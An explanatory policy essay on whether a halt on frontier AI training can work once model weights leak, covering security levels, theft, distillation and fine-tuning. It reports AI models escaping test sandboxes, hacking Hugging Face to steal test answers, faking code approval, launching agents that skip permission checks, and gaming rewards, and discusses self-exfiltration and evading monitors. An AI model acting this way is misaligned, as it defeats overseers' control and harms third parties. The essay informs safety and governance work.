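# Halting compliant AI developers after frontier model weights have leaked or spread

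## What a halt controls and why leaked weights threaten it

A halt on frontier AI is an order by governments, or an agreement among them, to stop training or further developing the most capable AI models. Its supporters want time to learn how to keep very capable systems under human control, and time for societies to decide what such systems may do. Like any rule, a halt stops only compliant developers, meaning the companies and state projects that obey it willingly or because someone can make them.

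Halting AI has an added difficulty because months of training produce a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model. Thieves can steal the file, an employee can leak it, or the developer can publish it. After this spread, or diffusion, people beyond the halt's reach have copies. These outside holders can run the model, and perhaps improve it, while compliant developers remain halted. The worry is that the halt would then mainly restrain the developers who least needed it.

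### Weights, training and inference

The file contains the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them. In training, an automated process repeatedly feeds data through the network and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Pre-training comes first and teaches the model general patterns from very large datasets. Post-training is any training after that. It usually takes much less compute and can teach the model to follow instructions, refuse certain requests or work through long problems. Inference is running the finished model, which doesn't change the weights and takes far fewer chips than training did.

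Engineers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They often measure the capacity of a cluster of mixed chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips that would provide the same computing power.

A halt usually targets training because training is conspicuous, requiring thousands of expensive, specialised chips working together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They would prefer to limit models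 by capability, but no one can reliably predict capabilities before training, so they use the number of operations used in training as a proxy. They add that inspectors can check whether someone is creating a new model much more easily than whether an existing model is doing something dangerous.

### A halt in figures: the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at every mental task. They wrote out a whole treaty, article by article, which makes it a useful example. In it, the United States and China lead a coalition of states, and each can veto decisions by the coalition's technical body. The treaty relies mainly on three limits on training. The last column of the table below shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach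 each limit.

| Limit | Operations | Rule above the limit | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored threshold | 10²² FLOP | Developers report the run in advance; US and Chinese inspectors must approve it | 7.3 days |
| Post-training threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement | about 73 days |
| Strict threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on any training run | 2 years |

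Scher and colleagues give the top and bottom times in the table, and the middle one can be calculated the same way. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak low-precision rate perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, 10²² operations take about 630,000 seconds, or a little over a week. Each step up the table multiplies the time by about ten.

The strict threshold was already below the state of the art in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low as a buffer against better methods, and they kept it in the conference version of the paper, presented in 2026.

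The post-training threshold matters most for leaked weights. Many of the models already past 10²⁴ are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the weights for download. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly prevent people from using these models, but they think states can prevent large modifications. So the draft accepts that existing open-weight models will spread and relies on the 10²³ limit to keep outside holders from improving them much. A cluster small enough to escape inspection could reach that limit in about ten weeks.

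The draft agreement doesn't cover such a cluster because its rules apply only above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025). Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, states must find every larger cluster on their territory and bring it into a declared facility. They must update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The definition of a cluster also includes chips in separate places that share fast network links, and it caps total chip memory, since a developer could otherwise split one forbidden run across many small sites. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because individuals almost never own that many chips, and partly because smaller clusters are increasingly infeasible to find. They admit that even this limit will be hard to enforce.

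New chips are easier to track because Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them. Under the draft, inspectors follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and states outside the agreement should expect a refusal if they try to buy chips. Inspectors also check what the chips are doing at the declared sites. They might use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a workload that the operator has declared. If none of this gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

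All of this would erode without the draft's restrictions on research, which are its most contentious part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model of given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years of unhindered research, a training run that now takes 10²⁴ operations would need only about 1.2 × 10²², which 16 H100s could finish in nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore has states ban research that makes general-purpose training more efficient, spreads training over scattered sites, or yields better AI chips. Compliance would be checked through interviews, auditors and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top AI companies employ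 only about 5,000 technical staff, though tens of thousands of people attend the field's main conferences.

### Training, post-training and inference as separate targets

These rules mostly restrict training. In an earlier MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish three capacities that a government might need: restricting training, post-training and inference. Limits on training can prevent a dangerous model from being built, but once one exists, governments need control over inference, and limits on training become less relevant.

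Diffusion makes that shift harder to manage. A company that runs a dangerous model on its own servers can switch it off, but once the weights have spread, stopping the model means reaching every machine that could run a copy. Barnett and colleagues rate how ready the tools for each job are. They find no technical hurdles to compute thresholds, data centre inspections or limits on open release. Monitoring or restricting consumer computers gets their lowest grade, which they reserve for tools that lack even a working prototype or a settled definition. The same grade goes to models that run only on particular hardware and models that resist further training, two inventions that would make a leak much less harmful. They hope to leave consumer computers alone, but say that hope fails if sufficiently advanced models have proliferated or dangerous work has come to need very little compute.

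The MIRI draft depends on timing in the same way. Scher and colleagues say that a halt must come before anyone trains a model that could do catastrophic harm through inference alone or automate much of AI research. In August 2025 they thought that existing models did not obviously qualify, but that judgement is now dated. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

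### Where the demand for a halt stands

Few people inside the industry are asking for anything like the MIRI draft. The main joint demand from insiders is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026. The blogger thezvi, who reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

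The signers write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that the world may need an option to buy time, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing frontier AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, propose a threshold or date, or mention weights that have already leaked. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said that they want to be able to pause later rather than pause now. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose reply thezvi also reprints, thought the text understated a danger that some experts consider more than 90 percent likely.

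The statement followed an incident that had shaken the companies, in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan also reports that the US government had been restricting new models for the previous two months. Export controls stopped access to two Anthropic models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted access and fell well short of halting development, but they show that the government can make US companies comply.

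Since then, discussion has stayed on pacing, which *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) defines as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. In late September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Amodei did commit Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström, who wants a full stop, found the offer so small that it nearly left him speechless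 (2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

One intermediate proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would have companies move chips away from research on new capabilities. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway rise in ability once AI does the AI research) by about a year. They doubt that a year is enough, and would use it to put something more durable in place, such as the MIRI agreement.

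### The argument from leaked weights

Scher and colleagues agree that a halt by only the cautious parties would not last. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a US–Chinese halt without global enforcement might last a couple of years. Those estimates are for rivals who have to catch up, whereas a rival who obtains the frontier model's weights starts level with the developers who have just stopped.

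Written out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The weights of a capable model get out, by theft, leak or release.
2. Nobody can recall the copies.
3. Outside holders can develop the model further, and are not confined to running it as it is.
4. They have enough hardware to do so.
5. They can reach dangerous ability before the halt has done its work.

Therefore a halt that binds only the compliant developers fails.

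Each premise can fail separately, and the argument needs all of them. Developers might guard their strongest models well enough that only weaker ones spread. A single thief might have the only copy, and lose it. Holders might be able to run a model and have no idea how to improve it, or know how and lack the chips, or have both and be too slow. Someone who gives each premise four chances in five, and treats them as independent, should give the whole chain about one in three. (They are not really independent. A state that can steal weights from a well-defended company probably owns a good many chips too, and that pushes the figure up.)

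The premise about timing also depends on what the halt is for. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would keep their halt until alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, has a years-long record of success, which they expect could take decades. If outside holders of the weights need five years to reach dangerous ability, they could undermine MIRI's halt but would be too late to undermine Amodei's plan.

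## How weights get out and why they cannot be called back

The argument from leaked weights begins with the claims that a capable model's weights will get out and that nobody can then get them back. There is little doubt about the second claim. How likely the weights are to get out, and how much it matters, depends on the route, because different routes give them to different actors. A state that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself, and it probably has the chips to run them. After a public leak or release, anyone can get the weights, but most people have hardly any chips to run them on.

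### Theft and the five security levels

The US research organisation RAND (2024) drew up a widely used scale for how well a developer protects its weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. They defined a security level (SL) for each group and listed the measures a developer would need to reach it.

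| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Ordinary cloud security, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, well-guarded encryption keys |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
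| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A network with no connection to the outside world, eight independent layers |

SL4 is meant to withstand operations that a leading agency can mount more than 100 times a year, and SL5 the handful to which the most capable states give priority. Stealing frontier weights could plausibly be one of those priorities. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Current best practice at the frontier companies still falls short of SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

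The upper levels are also the least certain part of the scale. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about state attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the story (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has looked into how well the two companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well short of what would stop a state like China.

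Anthropic disputed the ratings and objected that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, since outsiders can miss defences, but Anthropic's own description of its security supports a similar conclusion. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, says that Anthropic designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The company places sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use new chains of unknown software flaws, out of scope. It says that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher standard of protecting against them.

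Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, had listed the exclusions as state programmes that target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so Anthropic's own account also seems to put it slightly below that level. The company and its critics disagree about who may assign the rating, but they hardly disagree about whether Anthropic could keep out a determined Chinese operation.

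The companies could tighten their security further. Rosen's remedies, reported in Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), are cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and letting fewer employees near sensitive material. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit authorised access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. Each of these measures would take time away from research at a company racing its competitors, which may be why Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require them. A developer under a halt would lose much less research time to them.

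*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published at the end of August, describes a company-wide effort that began in April, after Anthropic concluded that its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. A second employee must approve any access to weights, and privileged accounts must re-authenticate every hour.

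According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect for three reasons: it keeps adding data centres from providers with uneven security, attackers are benefiting from better AI faster than defenders are improving, and the motive for theft grows as companies close off legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities.

A model can be stolen even if it is never released. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal-only model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its best public one. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi writes that a theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and objects that the company still leaves state attackers out of scope. A halt on training would leave such models on their current servers, with the same defences.

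### How long it takes to copy the file out

The size of the weWeights file has offered some protection, because moving terabytes out of a data centre takes time, and each day of copying gives the defenders another chance to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief could first compress the file by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. They estimated that this would cut the time for a covert theft over a network from months to days.

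One model of weight theft assumes that the intruder is already inside the server and faces the same risk of discovery every day. If that daily risk is *p* and the copying takes *T* days, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If the daily risk is 1 percent and the full file takes 100 days to copy, the thief succeeds about 37 percent of the time. If the file is 16 times smaller, the copying takes just over six days and the chance of success rises to about 94 percent.

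The figures call for some caution. Brown and colleagues ran their main tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model. Larger models looked even easier to compress, but the team judged that by how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test restored versions of the large models. A thief would also have to repair the compressed copy with further training, though this would cost far less than building the model from scratch. The estimate also leaves out insiders who can walk out with a storage drive, for whom file size is not much of an obstacle.

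Limits on outgoing data, the first control on Anthropic's list, therefore delay theft less than the size of the file suggests. RAND's experts already disagreed about such limits in 2024. Some thought they were incredibly useful and would cost little in lost business, while others thought they would badly disrupt legitimate use without stopping theft.

### What thieves are known to have taken

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no theft of a frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. None of the incidents made public since then involved the theft of weights.

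The most serious incident was at Anthropic in April 2026. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an access key, ai.rud.is reports. The key let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They reached Mythos Preview the same day Anthropic launched it for a small group of partners, according to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the hole the same day. An access key lets its holder send questions to the model and read the answers, but the weights stay on the company's servers, so nobody obtained a copy of them.

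Other thefts have involved technical knowledge. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. A Google engineer left with more than 500 documents about the design of the company's AI chips, according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. Such knowledge matters because a thief who also has the weights will want to improve them. It is also harder to guard because, as RAND points out in a later study of algorithmic insights, it is spread across many people and systems, while the weights are stored in a file.

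The lack of publicly known thefts of frontier weights is some evidence that criminals have not stolen them, since a gang with a frontier model would probably try to sell it, ransom it or boast about it. It is much weaker evidence about states. An intelligence agency would run a stolen model quietly on its own machines, and a victim that noticed might have commercial and diplomatic reasons to keep quiet too, so the public record would look the same if a state had already succeeded.

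### Leaks and deliberate releases

In the only known leaks of frontier weights, the files got out through people who had permission to hold them. In February 2023 Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download. Early in 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access and said the leaked copy carried a watermark. RAND cites one of the two incidents as a certain case of a leading model leaking irreversibly and the other as an arguable case.

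Both leaked models have since been surpassed, but the incidents still show how easily weights can leak by accident, since neither involved a break-in. Every outside party that receives the file adds employees and computers that the developer doesn't control. The leading US companies now mostly let customers send requests to a model that runs in a data centre. This keeps the file away from customers, but not from the cloud companies whose machines run it.

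Weights can also get out without any lapse, because some developers release them deliberately. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in July 2026. It launched a stronger version, K3.1 Pro, on October 23 and published its weights on November 4. During the twelve days in between, Moonshot could still have switched the new model off or changed it for everyone. Since then, it can only publish another version and hope that people prefer it.

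According to an October report in The Next Web, Moonshot tried to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above the previous model's 33 percent. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can try to train the missing material back in.

Most of the capable models now in circulation were released by their developers, and these models trail the best closed ones by months. Release is also the easiest route to block by law, because publishers act openly and can be located. But a law against publication binds only the companies within its jurisdiction, so a halt agreed by the United States and its allies would not have delayed either Kimi release.

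The comparison with theft depends partly on what an outside holder gains. The blogger at ai.rud.is considers GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, as capable at hacking as Mythos 5, which Anthropic makes available only by invitation. If that's right, a thief interested in hacking would gain little by stealing Mythos 5. Someone who wants to automate AI research would still have reason to try to steal Model 2.

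### A model that copies itself out

A model might also copy its own weights out of its developer's systems, which researchers call self-exfiltration. Anthropic lists this as one of eight ways a badly behaved model could cause catastrophe. In August, the company wrote that it must now guard against its own models hacking their way out of its systems.

The concern became less theoretical over the summer of 2026. OpenAI models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from a sealed test environment, then broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those models had not needed to escape, because an outside evaluator had left the internet connection open by mistake. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times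 with several models, with their usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In ten of the runs a model acted against real targets. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for it.

No model copied its own weights in the incidents that Anthropic describes, and self-exfiltration would require more than these models did. During a test, a model acts inside a closed-off environment, or sandbox. The weights are on other machines, which the sandbox contacts over a network. A model that breaks out of the sandbox can reach new computers, but its weights stay where they were. To copy them out, it would have to break into the servers that hold them and move terabytes of data past the same limits that a human thief would face.

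Agents that work inside the company start much closer to the weights. Anthropic has described an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to launch others that skipped permission checks, and nobody was monitoring any of them. Staff found out when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake by the agent, though it has no monitoring record to check. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the episode, but as of August its monitoring still didn't cover all use on such clusters.

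Anthropic thinks self-exfiltration by its present models is unlikely. As thezvi summarises its argument, a model would have to reason about the theft at length to succeed even once, and monitors would catch at least one attempt along the way. He accepts that today's models probably lack strong covert abilities, but he is unconvinced that the company can reliably stop future models. He also rejects its assumption that somebody would contain the damage if Model 2 did get out.

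His scepticism about the future seems fair, because the argument relies on models being poor at hiding their plans, which may not last. For now, though, a human thief using an AI agent looks like the bigger risk. Many of the same defences, such as blocking outgoing traffic and removing unnecessary access to weights, hinder both human and AI intruders.

### Distillation, which copies ability without the file

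A competitor can gain some of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Companies routinely distill their own models, but the practice is disputed when a competitor gets around access restrictions to distill someone else's.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) contains its most detailed accusations of distillation so far, alleging campaigns since February by seven companies based in China. CyberScoop names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Zhipu among them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Moonshot alone used 5,380 fraudulent accounts and collected more than 23 million exchanges, or over 4,000 per account. US government agencies also issued a warning about distillation in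 September.

Anthropic counts a campaign as successful when it yields about 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. Moonshot allegedly collected more than 2,000 times that volume. But we can't tell from the volume how much Moonshot's models improved, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks distillation is not the main reason for Chinese progress.

There are good reasons to side with Lambert on the larger question. Imitation requires an existing model, so a distiller still needs its own pre-training, chips and engineers. Brown and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that models distilled through queries alone usually perform much worse than the original. But Anthropic's tests suggest that the gain from distillation isn't trivial. When the company trained base models on transcripts from its products, they improved on coding and hacking tests. Shortening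 and paraphrasing the intermediate reasoning in those transcripts clearly reduced the improvement in both areas, though the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls these defences "not yet highly robust" and, as of mid-July, applied them to only one model.

Under a halt, distillation would be much easier to contain than a leak. The original developer can stop the supply of answers by closing accounts, hiding more of the reasoning or taking the model offline. Transcripts already collected remain useful, but they contain only what the model put into its answers, whereas someone with the weights can keep producing new answers indefinitely.

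Anthropic says it expects more attempts at theft partly because defences against distillation make that lawful-looking route more expensive. A company that closes its accounts to foreign competitors should therefore expect some of them, or their governments, to try harder to steal its weights.

### Why recall fails

Once the file is out, each copy is as good as the original and costs almost nothing to make. A two-terabyte file fits on a portable drive the size of a phone. At the lower end of the compression that Brown and colleagues achieved, it would take up about 125 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. RAND's researchers conclude that once a model has been published, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

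A court can order a website to remove a download, which makes the file harder to get but doesn't affect people who already have it. Asking a state to return stolen weights doesn't help much either, because the state has probably never admitted to having them and so can't promise to delete them.

Suppose instead that everyone cooperates. Two governments agree to a halt, and each promises to delete its most dangerous model. Each would want proof that the other had done so, which is already difficult because of the number of copies in ordinary use. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at that point, so that they can go back if something goes wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A checkpoint from late in a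 run can be almost as capable as the finished model, so deleting only the finished model would leave most of the danger in place.

Deployment also creates more copies of the finished model. In early 2026 Anthropic offered its main models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also had versions for US national security work on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, whose users need security clearances. A Chinese inspector is unlikely to be allowed in to confirm that no copy remains there, and an American inspector is just as unlikely to be allowed into a Chinese military data centre.

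Even with unlimited access, inspectors could verify only the disks and files that someone produces for them. They can watch an operator wipe a disk and compare a file's digital fingerprint with that of the model in question, but neither step can rule out a copy on another drive in a safe. A developer could present its logs of every copy ever made, and good logs would make cheating riskier because a whistleblower could contradict them. But the party under suspicion keeps the logs, and it has more reason to hold back a copy as the other side deletes its own.

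The MIRI draft can rely on a register of chips, but no one could keep a comparable register of model files. Once a model has spread, governments can't find out who has it, so those that want to control it have to control the means of running and training it.

Deleting weights may still be worthwhile when nobody can verify it. A developer that destroys old checkpoints and spare copies leaves less for thieves to find, and RAND warns that one poorly protected copy can undo good security everywhere else. Unverified deletion would help protect the developer's own country from theft, but it would not give a rival the assurance it wants.

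### Remedies built into the model

If copies can't be recalled, developers might try to make them useless to unauthorized users, for example by tying the weights to particular hardware. The developer would keep the file encrypted and store the keys in approved chips, so someone who stole only the file couldn't read the weights.

The nearest existing technology is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that other software on the machine can't read. RAND made it part of SL4, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024 they described it as feasible in the near term but still early in its development and not ready for production. It would make theft much harder because the weights would no longer be readable in the server's memory, where Brown and colleagues assume the thief finds them.

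The weakness of confidential computing is that the weights it protects are ordinary, so an attacker who gets past that protection once has a file that runs anywhere. So does an insider who finds an old, unencrypted checkpoint. A truly hardware-bound model would have to fail on the wrong chips even after decryption, and in 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave that idea their lowest grade for readiness.

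They gave the same grade to models that resist further training. The aim is to publish or lose a model without giving others the means to alter it. If an outside holder tried to restore a dangerous skill or remove a refusal, the training would fail or ruin the model. But the holder has all the weights and can adjust them in any way the developer could. With enough data and chips, the holder could even retrain the model from scratch. Resistance can therefore only make tampering more expensive. A high enough expense would stop hobbyists and small criminal groups, but a state with a large data centre could probably afford it.

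Neither invention would help with models already in circulation, since a developer has to build in the protection before the weights get out. The developer also has to want it. A company that publishes weights so that others can build on them has no reason to tie them to approved chips or make them hard to train, and would lose users if it did.

Watermarking is more mature and less ambitious. The developer hides a pattern in the weights that survives copying and can later identify their origin. Brown and colleagues tested it alongside two other defences, one that makes weights harder to compress and one that makes them harder for an intruder to find. They considered watermarking the most attractive because it is cheap and reasonably robust. It could help a company prove that a model on someone else's servers is its own, and give a government grounds for sanctions or prosecution, but it would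 not stop the stolen model from working.

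## What a holder of leaked weights can and cannot do with them

Anyone who holds a leaked model can run it, but the third premise of the argument from leaked weights is that outside holders can also develop it further. People who warn that development would continue outside a halt sometimes mean that holders would find new uses for a frozen copy, whose weights never change, and sometimes mean that holders would make a better model, either by training the copy further or by using it to build a successor. A frozen copy can do a great deal of harm, but its abilities stay roughly where they were on the day of the leak, so outsiders have to make a better model to overtake the halted developers.

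### Running a frozen copy

Someone who runs a model on their own machines avoids the developer's customer checks, request filters and account bans. A developer can publish filters alongside open weights, but users can trivially switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

Many uses of open weights are ordinary. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, uses Kimi K2.6 for lower-level work, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). British and American government institutes tested the newer Kimi K3's hacking ability and found it well behind the best recent models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 steps of an attack, while the leading US models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight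 AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes still concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had directed it at them and given it initial access.

Holders can also get better results from a leaked model over time without changing its weights. Models do better on hard problems when they have more computing power to work through them, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main sources of recent gains. Results also depend on the software around the model. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max on a set of AI training tasks. With the same weights, it scored about 20 in OpenAI's own agent software and 7.7 in an open-source alternative. A thief who has only the weights may therefore get much worse results at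 first than the developer's paying customers do.

### Removing refusals

A holder can also train away the model's refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have already produced thousands of open-weight language models fine-tuned (given a small amount of further training) specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards.

Some developers do little to prevent misuse of their models' weights. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025 without tamper-resistant safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025). The larger model was soon being downloaded more than three million times a month. Kimi K3 needed little tampering because it already helped the two institutes' testers with exploits and offensive operations without refusing, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier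 US models by a wide margin* reports.

Removing a model's refusals exposes abilities it already has, without adding new ones. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between half a billion and 405 billion weights, the gap in dangerous ability between versions with and without refusals widened as the models grew. The gap would probably be larger still for a stolen frontier model, because its developer also relies on filters and account bans, which don't apply to someone running the stolen weights.

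### Training the model further

Developers once used post-training mainly to make models polite and usable. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements in ability now increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. This helps anyone who has a model's weights but can't afford to build a model from scratch.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much post-training can change a model. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers from Moonshot's announcement that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. Moonshot gave it much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever worked. In about three months, the share of false claims on a deliberately hard test fell from 23.4 to 8.3 percent. The hacking score more than doubled, even though Moonshot had removed the material about cyberattacks.

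Anyone who downloaded K3 in July therefore had roughly the starting point for K3.1 Pro. Very few of them could have turned it into K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot ran reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task and had the people who built the base model. But a company can do useful work with another developer's weights. Fortune reports that Cursor, an American firm that makes programming tools, used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2.

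A holder without such engineers might ask an AI agent to do the work, and the benchmark by Rank and colleagues measures how well agents do it. Each agent has ten hours on a single H100 to raise a small base model's score on a given test. It has internet access but gets no starter code or training data. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model, and another AI model checks for cheating. The benchmark pairs each of four base models with each of seven tests, in areas such as mathematics, coding and health advice, for a total of 28 combinations.

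In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma 3 4B on a coding test where Gemma initially scored zero. Claude found a public dataset and started training Gemma on about 203,000 examples, but ran out of time. It cut the number to 20,000, fixed a missing file, then trained again on 30,000. After nine hours and twenty minutes, Gemma scored 37.3 percent. Using Claude cost $4.62, and using the chip cost up to about $30.

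In March 2026 the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 across all the combinations. The base models averaged 7.5, and the original developers' post-trained versions averaged 51.1. But the base models scored 18.1 without further training when each question came after a few worked examples, so the agents may have spent much of their effort teaching models to answer in the expected form.

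Agents did better when the target was narrow. One raised Gemma 3 4B's score on function calling (issuing correctly formatted commands to other software) to 89 percent, while Google's own version scored 67 percent. But Google had a harder job than a holder who wants one particular skill, because it wanted a model that was good at many things, and official post-training takes thousands of chip-hours.

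The agents have improved quickly. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* puts the best agent at 27.9. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported newer results for one of the four base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B:

| Who did the post-training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (untouched base model) | 4.5 |
| Agent running Grok 4.5 | 19.9 |
| Agent running GPT-5.5 | 27.5 |
| Agent running Kimi K3 | 30.3 |
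| Agent running Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 |
| Agent running GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 |
| Alibaba's own team | 44.8 |

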